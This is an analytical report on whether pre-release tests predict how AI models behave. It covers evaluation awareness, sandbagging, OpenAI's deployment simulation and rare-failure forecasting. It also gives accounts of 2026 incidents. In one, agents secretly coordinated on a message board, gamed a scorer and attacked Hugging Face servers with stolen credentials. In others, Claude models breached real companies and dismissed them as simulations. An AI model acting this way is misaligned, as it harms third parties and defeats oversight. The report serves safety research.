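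A model can underperform on a test without planning to. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes evaluators who planted false labels in some of GPT-5's tasks. The model refused more often when a label indicated a test of dangerous hacking skills, and it rarely mentioned the label in its final answer. A tester who counted those refusals as failures would have underestimated GPT-5's abilities.

*Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, in Business Standard, describes a more worrying motive from Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report. The company thinks a misaligned model might perform badly to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, the model seemed able to do so without alerting monitors built to catch it. The test didn't measure how often Astra would sandbag unasked. A model that did so, like one that held back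 in OpenAI's break-out tests, could leave its developer relying on containment too weak to hold it.

Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out which benchmark it was facing and decrypted the answers, so the scores overstated its skill at searching. But identifying a benchmark and decrypting its answers is also a capability, and arguably one more relevant to containment than searching is.

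### Mistaking reality for a test

A model may also behave worse because it thinks it is in a test. If the money, the servers and the people are imaginary, it can reason that nobody will get hurt. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a business simulation in which Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it. It also considered skipping a payment because the customers were part of the simulation.

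For such a model, $b_t$ is higher than $b_r$, so tests exaggerate the danger as long as it can tell them from real situations. But it can still do harm when it mistakes a real situation for a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30 per cent of the situations it takes to be tests and never in those it takes to be real. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 24 per cent of them. If it also mistakes 20 per cent of real situations for tests, it will misbehave in 6 per cent of real situations, and do the same damage to the servers' owner as if it had known they were real.

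This possibility complicates AISI's finding that Astra attacked software suppliers in a simulation. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in them. AISI writes in OpenAI's system card that the results are notably weaker evidence about real situations if Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the targets are fake. But AISI adds that models from another developer had wrongly described parts of the environment as simulated before acting against real targets in earlier security incidents. So a model's statement that a target is fake is poor evidence that it would have spared a real one.

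An escaped agent seems especially likely to mistake real systems for a test. It starts in an artificial environment, where it is right to assume that the servers are part of the test. If it finds an unintended route to the internet, it may get no sign that the servers it reaches there are real. Training models on increasingly realistic simulations could make this worse, because realistic details would no longer be evidence that a situation is real.

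### Behaviour that does not depend on awareness

Recognising a test doesn't make a model's results less predictive if the model behaves the same way whatever it believes about being tested, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic aims for this in the document that sets out Claude's intended values, where it allows Claude to point out a suspected test but calls it "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". Invariance has a practical advantage over making tests more realistic, because realistic tests will have to keep improving as models get better at spotting them.

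The Fable models illustrate how much invariance matters. We can take each model's cheating rates with and without the added line as $b_t$ and $b_r$. If both models recognised 80 per cent of tests and mistook 20 per cent of real situations for tests, the tests would understate the real cheating rate by about 16 percentage points for Fable 5.2 and about 2 for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's tests would therefore be the better guide to its behaviour, even though it cheats more.

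OpenAI reads the model's reasoning to try to find out whether its behaviour depends on awareness of being tested. It uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the work, and "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the result. In its honeypot test, OpenAI planted a vulnerable server near a very hard hacking task. The model counts as aware of the honeypot only if it suspects that the server is bait and leaves it alone for that reason, not if it merely realises that the task is a test. OpenAI concedes that this judgement relies on interpreting written reasoning and does not prove what caused the behaviour. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that a model that was only pretending to be aligned could have passed many of the published tests, and it includes the honeypot test in the evidence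 it questions.

Anthropic's audit comes closer to measuring an effect, since a score of 6 or more requires a link between awareness and a choice. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 achieved the best results of any model on that audit, and by cheema's account awareness shaped a choice in 36 per cent of its transcripts. A well-behaved model could produce both results, for example if awareness only made it more careful with requests it would have handled safely anyway. cheema complains that, in the card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how far to discount the audit.

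Experiments like peralice's could supply the missing number if developers ran them across a whole test suite, with and without the line, and published both rates. Large effects take few runs to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 34 to 7 per cent at the usual level of significance, a tester needs about 31 runs of each version. Distinguishing 2 per cent from 1 per cent takes about 2,300 runs of each, and distinguishing 0.2 from 0.1 per cent takes about 23,000. For the rarest and most serious behaviour, showing that the line makes no difference may therefore be as hard as showing that the model is safe.

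An unchanged rate is also ambiguous. The added line may have had no effect because Fable 5.1 behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, or because it had already recognised the honeypot without the line. To separate these explanations, testers would have to check in the same runs whether the line changed the model's belief about being tested, by questioning it afterwards or reading its internal states.

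## Forecasts made before release and checked afterwards

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which builds tests from real conversations to make them harder for models to recognise as tests, then checks the results by counting the same misbehaviour after release. OpenAI's trial of the method is the most direct measurement available of how well pre-deployment tests predict later behaviour, but it covers ordinary use of ChatGPT and no safeguard failures.

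### How deployment simulation works

Carroll, Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI describe five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with an older model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. The researchers freeze the list of misbehaviours and the instructions for a grader, another AI model that decides which replies count. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
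5. After release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The trial used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. Forecasts for three of the releases gave 60 pairs of predicted and actual rates.

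Basing tests on real conversations made the model much less likely to recognise them as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of simulated traffic as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real traffic and nearly 100 per cent of traditional evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, because the researchers made the others after the outcomes were known. The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then improved its simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The published results use the second set.

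OpenAI was also testing its own method on private data, with its own model as the grader, so outsiders can read the registered plan but cannot repeat the analysis. The team corrected two mistakes it found after seeing the outcomes, and both corrections made its method look worse. Using the same grader before and after release can also hide errors. If the grader misses half of all lies in both the simulation and real use, the forecast can look accurate even though both rates are half their true values.

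### Direction and rate

OpenAI already had another test for nine of the content categories, made of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In these categories, there were 13 cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between consecutive releases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92 per cent), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54 per cent). Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right in 84 per cent of the cases that met the same threshold.

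The simulation probably predicts the direction of change better than the difficult prompts do, but its advantage may be much smaller than the difference between 92 and 54 per cent. Those figures come from only 13 cases, and three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. None of the models failed any of the extremism prompts, so the difficult prompts predicted no change each time. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the difficult prompts in seven. If smaller changes also count, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

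The predicted rates correlated with the actual rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 15 or 7 per 100,000.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds. Some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others in every release, so last year's rates alone could predict much of the pattern. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

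The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

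The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, and the predicted direction of change was also wrong.

Before seeing the outcomes, the team had predicted that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change. It did not. The team scored each forecast *p* against the actual share *f* of bad replies by

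$$-\bigl[f\ln p+(1-f)\ln(1-p)\bigr],$$

which is lower when the forecast made the outcome less surprising. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Among the categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 it won 8 of 11, and among the more stable ones only 3 of 9.

Carroll and colleagues reasonably point out that a forecast of no change is hard to beat when little changes, and that developers most need to know about the changes. But a developer does not know beforehand which categories will change, so a forecast that is accurate only for those is hard to use by itself. The scoring rule also gives more weight to common misbehaviour. A bad forecast for fabricated facts was enough to erase the simulation's overall lead, while an error by a factor of more than three for extremism barely affected the score. Someone worried about rare and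 severe harm might want the opposite weighting.

The simulation had a better average score than the difficult prompts, but the team does not treat that result as confirmed because it corrected the inputs after seeing the outcomes. The first set of forecasts, the only one made entirely before release, had no statistically significant advantage over either alternative.

### Where the errors came from

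A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product or because users start to write different things. To separate the two, the team also ran GPT-5.4 on conversation openings from its own release. Let $r(X\to Y)$ be the rate at which model *X* misbehaves when it continues conversations from model *Y*, and $r(X)$ its rate in real use. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

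The left side is the forecast's total error. On the right, the first factor is the error from using old conversations, and the second is the error from an unrealistic simulation. If one is 2 and the other is 0.5, they cancel and the forecast looks perfect.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the simulation. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main problem with the simulation was that it generated replies with different software from that used to serve real users, which the team has since fixed. Tools such as web search are also hard to imitate because their results keep changing.

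The small error in forecasts from old conversations is encouraging, but it reflects only a mild change in use, since ChatGPT's users asked for broadly the same things in March as in December. Rates also often changed more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, though OpenAI changed its system prompts during that time. The team concludes that the most recent conversations may give the best forecasts.

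OpenAI's later reports leave the improved method mostly unchecked. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the simulation "still experimental" and warned that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the simulation had since changed too much for a fair comparison between the GPT-5.5 forecasts and the outcomes. OpenAI instead simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and found a median error of a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This checks how realistic the simulation is, but it does not test a forecast for a new model.

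### Agents at work inside OpenAI

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, but letting an unreleased agent use live systems could cause the harm the forecast is meant to prevent. Carroll and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent.

The simulator could consult the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. A third model was shown a real and a simulated continuation side by side and had to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated one in 11.6 per cent of cases when the simulator had none of this extra information, and in 49.5 per cent when it had all of it, almost the 50 per cent expected if the two were indistinguishable. When the team simulated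 GPT-5.4 on its own records, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

The GPT-5.6 system card contains the nearest thing to a checked forecast for agents. OpenAI simulated the work of Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, as a coding agent inside the company. It counted actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, disabling monitoring and getting around security controls. The simulation predicted that Sol would do such things more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reports that it found increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored Sol's real internal use.

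This is useful evidence about direction, and it concerns behaviour that matters after a safeguard fails. But the forecast did not rely on older models alone, because some of the simulated openings came from internal use of a near-final version of Sol. The simulation had also become easier to spot, and the judge mistook it for the real thing in 42 per cent of cases.

A forecast also includes only the misbehaviour that the monitor detects. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested this by removing one category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions. According to OpenAI, the monitor still gave 95 per cent of the serious cases at least the second-highest rating then in use for real traffic, but it rated fewer than half of them as serious. Human reviewers mainly looked at cases rated serious, so a new kind of misbehaviour could appear in the simulation without a person seeing it. Monitors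 and graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to judge its intentions, and OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot see its users' conversations, so the company also tried making forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In the main study, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. In about 64 per cent of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

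*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that 95 per cent of forecasts based on WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations, were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. The method also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, although the WildChat conversations predate that behaviour. An outside auditor could therefore get a rough idea of a chatbot's common failings.

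The forecasts were much worse for six categories connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or about having finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as those for the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size. Either way, old chats like those in WildChat are a poor substitute for records of agents at work, and they resemble the behaviour of an escaped agent even less.

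### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Deployment simulation cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to extrapolate from small samples to failures too rare to appear in them (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

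Their method uses the variation in a language model's answers to the same query. A query's elicitation probability, *p*, is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces 100 refusals may still have a *p* of 0.001. Researchers can estimate *p* by sampling many answers, or calculate the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model, so they learn something from a query even if it never produces harm in the test.

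The method then applies extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. It converts each *p* into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above $\psi$ tends to fall along a straight line, $a\psi+b$. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of *n* queries should be near the point where that share is 1/*n*, so its score is about

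$$Q(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},$$

where *a* is negative.

Every tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore adds the same amount to the worst score. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a *p* of $10^{-4}$, and the worst in 1,000 has a *p* of $10^{-3}$. The size of the exponent falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 for each further tenfold increase gives 2.25 for 10,000 queries and about 1.69 for 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries would thus produce a forecast that the worst query in 100,000 succeeds about 2 per cent of the time.

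Small probabilities also add up across queries. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Across all combinations of sample size and forecast size, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, it was within that range 86 per cent of the time.

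The extreme-value method's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72 per cent of them missed by less than one order, the rest must have missed by about 3.5 orders or more on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders. It also underestimated the danger 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the extreme-value method. This difference is important for a safety test because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

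Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is a narrow definition of harm. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In 75 per cent of cases, the method also correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

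Another experiment came closer to testing how an agent behaves when left to itself. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. A developer would need a forecast when no sampled prompt had yet made the bad choice the more likely one, and in those cases the average errors were 14 and 18 points. A model's choice between two options may also differ from what it does with real tools.

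All these "deployments" were larger samples from the same artificial source of queries, and none was more than 1,000 times the size of the test. Forecasting for a service with billions of queries would require extrapolating much further. Jones and colleagues think the fitted line could extend that far, but they did not check it against real use.

Later work has mostly found ways to measure rare behaviour with less computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's activations to make it less safe. It then samples answers from the altered model and corrects for how much likelier each answer is than in the original. If half the altered model's answers are harmful, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely as in the original, the original's rate of harmful answers is about one in 10,000. The method can estimate a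 rate around that size for a single query from 500 samples. It could provide the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues need for their forecasts, but it does not test those forecasts.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive answers to prompts drawn from a mathematically defined source. The estimates changed substantially when the researchers changed the source. They describe their probabilities as controlled reference measures and warn against treating them as rates in real use.

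### Why these forecasts stop at a safeguard failure

Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones, and OpenAI assumes that new conversations will resemble recent ones. Neither method has been tested on what a model does after its safeguards fail. Carroll and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", or sudden changes in what a model can act on. An agent that gets out of its sandbox undergoes such a change.

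A larger sample of ChatGPT conversations would not help, because it would not include the relevant situations. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the July breach involved a version of Sol without guardrails and an unreleased model, neither of which the public could use. OpenAI's simulation also regenerates only one turn. An agent may issue many commands within that turn, but the simulation does not show what it would do in later turns, after its earlier actions had changed the situation.

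Models that misbehave more in ordinary use may also misbehave more in high-stakes situations. Sheahan and Carroll used a model to judge how 15 models from four companies replied to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For 11 of these models, they compared the resulting ranking with one based on published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that puts models into simulated high-stakes situations. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. If this link proved reliable, ordinary traffic could at least help rank models by how they would behave after safeguards fail.

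Sheahan and Carroll also offer the more cautious explanation that common faults such as overconfidence and excessive compliance may account for the Petri scores too. Both scores had improved over time, so they may agree partly because newer models do better on both. Petri's situations are also tests, so agreement with its scores does not show how a model behaves in a real failure.

### What a comparable study of failures would need

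To repeat OpenAI's study for safeguard failures, researchers could take records of past incidents and blocked attempts, cut each one off just before the agent overstepped its limits, and let a new model continue with simulated tools. Companies would have to share these records, even when they are embarrassing. OpenAI's tool simulator suggests that the technical part is feasible, though the simulator would need to imitate third-party servers as well as the company's own code.

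The researchers would then register their forecasts, including the kinds of behaviour they expected and, for each kind, its rate and the direction of change from the previous model. They should include a forecast of no change, since that simple forecast did so well against OpenAI's method. They should also register a separate forecast based only on ordinary pre-release tests, because the value of those tests is in question. The rates at which Sol and Astra exceeded their permitted scope in OpenAI's tests could serve as such a forecast if somebody compared them with the two models' behaviour in later failures.

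The hardest part would be finding enough outcomes to check forecasts against. OpenAI checked its GPT-5.4 forecasts against about 700,000 conversations, whereas serious containment failures are few. A single failure can show whether a predicted kind of behaviour occurs, but estimating its rate takes many more. If agents attack outsiders in one failure out of ten, researchers would need about 80 independent failures to estimate that rate to within a factor of two. Many agents in one breach do not count as many independent failures, because they share a cause and may influence one another.

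Researchers could get a larger sample by staging failures in sealed environments. They would make forecasts from ordinary tests, switch off the safeguards, and score the forecasts against thousands of runs. This would measure how well ordinary tests predict staged failures. Only whether the results carry over to real failures would remain unmeasured, and researchers could roughly check that against a handful of real incidents.

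Developers' precautions would make the forecasts harder to score. A company that receives an alarming forecast should retrain the model or withhold it, and then nobody learns whether the forecast was right. This would leave only models with reassuring forecasts, so the study would also have to report on withheld models, perhaps by testing them in the staged failures. An outside body could hold and score the forecasts so that no company is the only judge of its own predictions.

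## What agents did when containment failed in 2026

In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got past the limits set for them and acted against real organisations' computer systems. Most of the documented cases arose during testing by the companies or an outside evaluator, not in public products. The testers had usually switched off the filters that block hacking to measure what the models could do. These cases are the closest thing to real outcomes for checking what pre-deployment evaluations predicted.

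### Warning signs at OpenAI

On 8 May 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI was working on a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it required files from the internet that the agent could not reach. After a long search for a workaround, the agent tried unsuccessfully to attack Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for its agents. On 12 May, another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

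By 26 May, agents had used the store to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test gained administrator control of the store. A security tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The run continued until the agents' traffic crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI then revoked the agents' credentials, blocked their route to administrator control and rebuilt the store, which erased the messages. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

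Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. But one of its teams had seen the board in May, and its responders had connected it to the hacking test in June. This knowledge did not reach the people who decided to resume testing.

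Rebuilding the store deleted the old messages but did not undo the habits agents had learned in training. The internal research model that later drove the breach had been in training while the message board and the unintended internet access existed. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind this model, it found that agents had probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more often as training went on, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular date, which the website did not allow. The agent took administrator control of its machine and changed the date anyway. By 8 July, agents were writing to one another again.

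### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In the July test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes that were supposed to isolate them from one another. It later invited two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour.

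METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The internal research model powered about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol the rest.

Most of the discussion concerned tasks that the agents could not complete. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that were allowed to reason more were also more likely to take part.

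Within hours, agents had worked out how to obtain the hidden text without using the specified flaw. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the text. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and believed the scorer would also examine how they had found the text and fail them for cheating. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool the check they expected.

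METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report gives more weight to the search for ready-made solutions, though OpenAI also says many agents continued the attack days after finding the correct text. METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model classified about 60 per cent as mainly wanting information about the scorer, and about 30 per cent as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely.

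The agents' false belief about the scorer would have made the attack hard to forecast in detail. Someone who knew only the model and the task might have predicted that the agents would cheat and then stop once they had the answer.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. They eventually ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

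That figure is weak evidence of what a lone agent would do, because each agent could see hundreds of others taking part, and many received assignments or encouragement from them. The 700 participants therefore count as roughly one observation for estimating how often a breach leads to an attack on outsiders.

### Agents that held back

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. METR describes one that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another had a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's servers. It decided not to do either but continued to use stolen credentials. A third asked on the message board about emailing a researcher from a hijacked machine to request access to data. It dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access).

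The agents' scruples rarely changed what they did. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none that tried. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead.

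An evaluator who asked these agents whether the attack was permissible could easily have misjudged them. Many would have correctly said no, because they wrote in their own reasoning that it was not permissible before going ahead. The vetoed email also suggests that the agents' restraint depended on the kind of harm, since they hesitated more to deceive a researcher than to break into a company.

### What had been foreseen

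Reward hacking was no surprise, since OpenAI had published work on it a decade earlier and all current frontier language models do it to some extent. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026 and appeared in May, had found that agents often broke their constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. PropensityBench had shown in simulations that agents may turn to a forbidden tool when the permitted one keeps failing, and do so more often under pressure. This evidence supported a forecast that agents given impossible tasks would cheat, and that the cheating would get worse as tasks got harder.

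Persistence was also foreseeable, because OpenAI had trained the internal research model to be persistent. But the company had not worked out what a persistent model would do when given an impossible task. Its agents rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods the longer they worked. None of the published forecasts included an estimate of how many agents would do this.

METR's Frontier Risk Report had also judged small "rogue deployments" plausible, meaning groups of agents that operate without their developer's knowledge or permission. The July breach partly fits this description. The agents pursued their own projects for 11 days before OpenAI noticed on 19 July. But they mostly ran on machines that OpenAI had assigned to them, in runs that OpenAI had started, and there were far too many of them to count as a small deployment. The forecast was right about the general kind of event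 and did not rule out a larger one, so the breach does not refute it.

The scale and organisation of the agents' cooperation seem to have surprised everyone. OpenAI had evidence from May that agents would leave each other notes, but in July the agents also divided up the work, set rules for who could stop whom, and handed unfinished projects to agents with more time left. One agent sent about 10 per cent of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with that agent.

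METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time. A capability test that runs each agent alone cannot measure what hundreds of them can do by sharing discoveries.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, to get information for the others. An agent that cares only about its score should let others take such risks, but METR noticed no free-riding of this kind. This may be partly because many volunteers believed the scorer would fail them anyway and thought they had little to lose. OpenAI suspects that its training for teamwork also contributed. It had taught its models to collaborate on a shared task through an official tool, and they seem to have extended the habit to unfamiliar agents with different tasks.

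OpenAI later found signs of this in its training records. Over one training run, the total rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. A developer who tracked only the total would have missed the change.

These trends look clearer now than they could have in May, because OpenAI found them after the breach, with monitors it had improved to catch this behaviour. Large training runs produce many oddities, and nobody has published how many others looked equally alarming but did not lead to a breach. If there were 200 such oddities and one led to a breach, it would have been reasonable to give each about a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so. Hindsight may therefore exaggerate the importance of a note about a protein database, but that is a much weaker excuse for the events of late June, when agents took control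 of a shared system during the same kind of test that OpenAI restarted in July.

### Three Anthropic models and real targets

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, which Anthropic grouped into three incidents, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

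An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. These models could reach the internet because a misconfiguration had left the connection open, not because they had broken out. Their instructions were to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional target's network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and did not specify which systems were off limits. The models ran without the usual filters and monitoring but had been through their normal safety training.

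Each incident involved a different model, and the three responded differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company of the same name. It did this in four runs, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four it came to recognise that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.
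- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had first reasoned that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- **An internal research model** could not reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. When it realised that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, it stopped.

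The research model was the newest of the three. Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from so few cases but found the pattern mildly encouraging, since it was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. It also considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe the targets were part of the exercise.

Anthropic revised both judgements after a longer investigation. Its researchers restarted the models many times from particular points in the original runs, sometimes after changing the evidence the models could see. The internal research model kept attacking in most of these reruns. Its decision to stop in the original run may therefore have been luck, and the apparent improvement from one model to the next rested partly on that one run.

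The reruns also cast doubt on Mythos 5's stated reason for continuing. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier history, were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

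A model's remark that a target is fake may therefore be an excuse for an attack it would carry out anyway. If so, an attack in a simulated test may be a fair guide to the model's behaviour on the real internet.

Anthropic later built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the rates to real situations. It has not published evidence that would show whether the newer models acted because they believed they were in a simulation or only used that as an excuse.

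### What Anthropic's earlier tests had shown

Anthropic's tests had already revealed milder versions of this behaviour. The company had reported Claude Fable 5's price-fixing in a simulated business and had caught Claude Mythos Preview searching for users' credentials. But it says its pre-release audits gave no warning of anything this severe.

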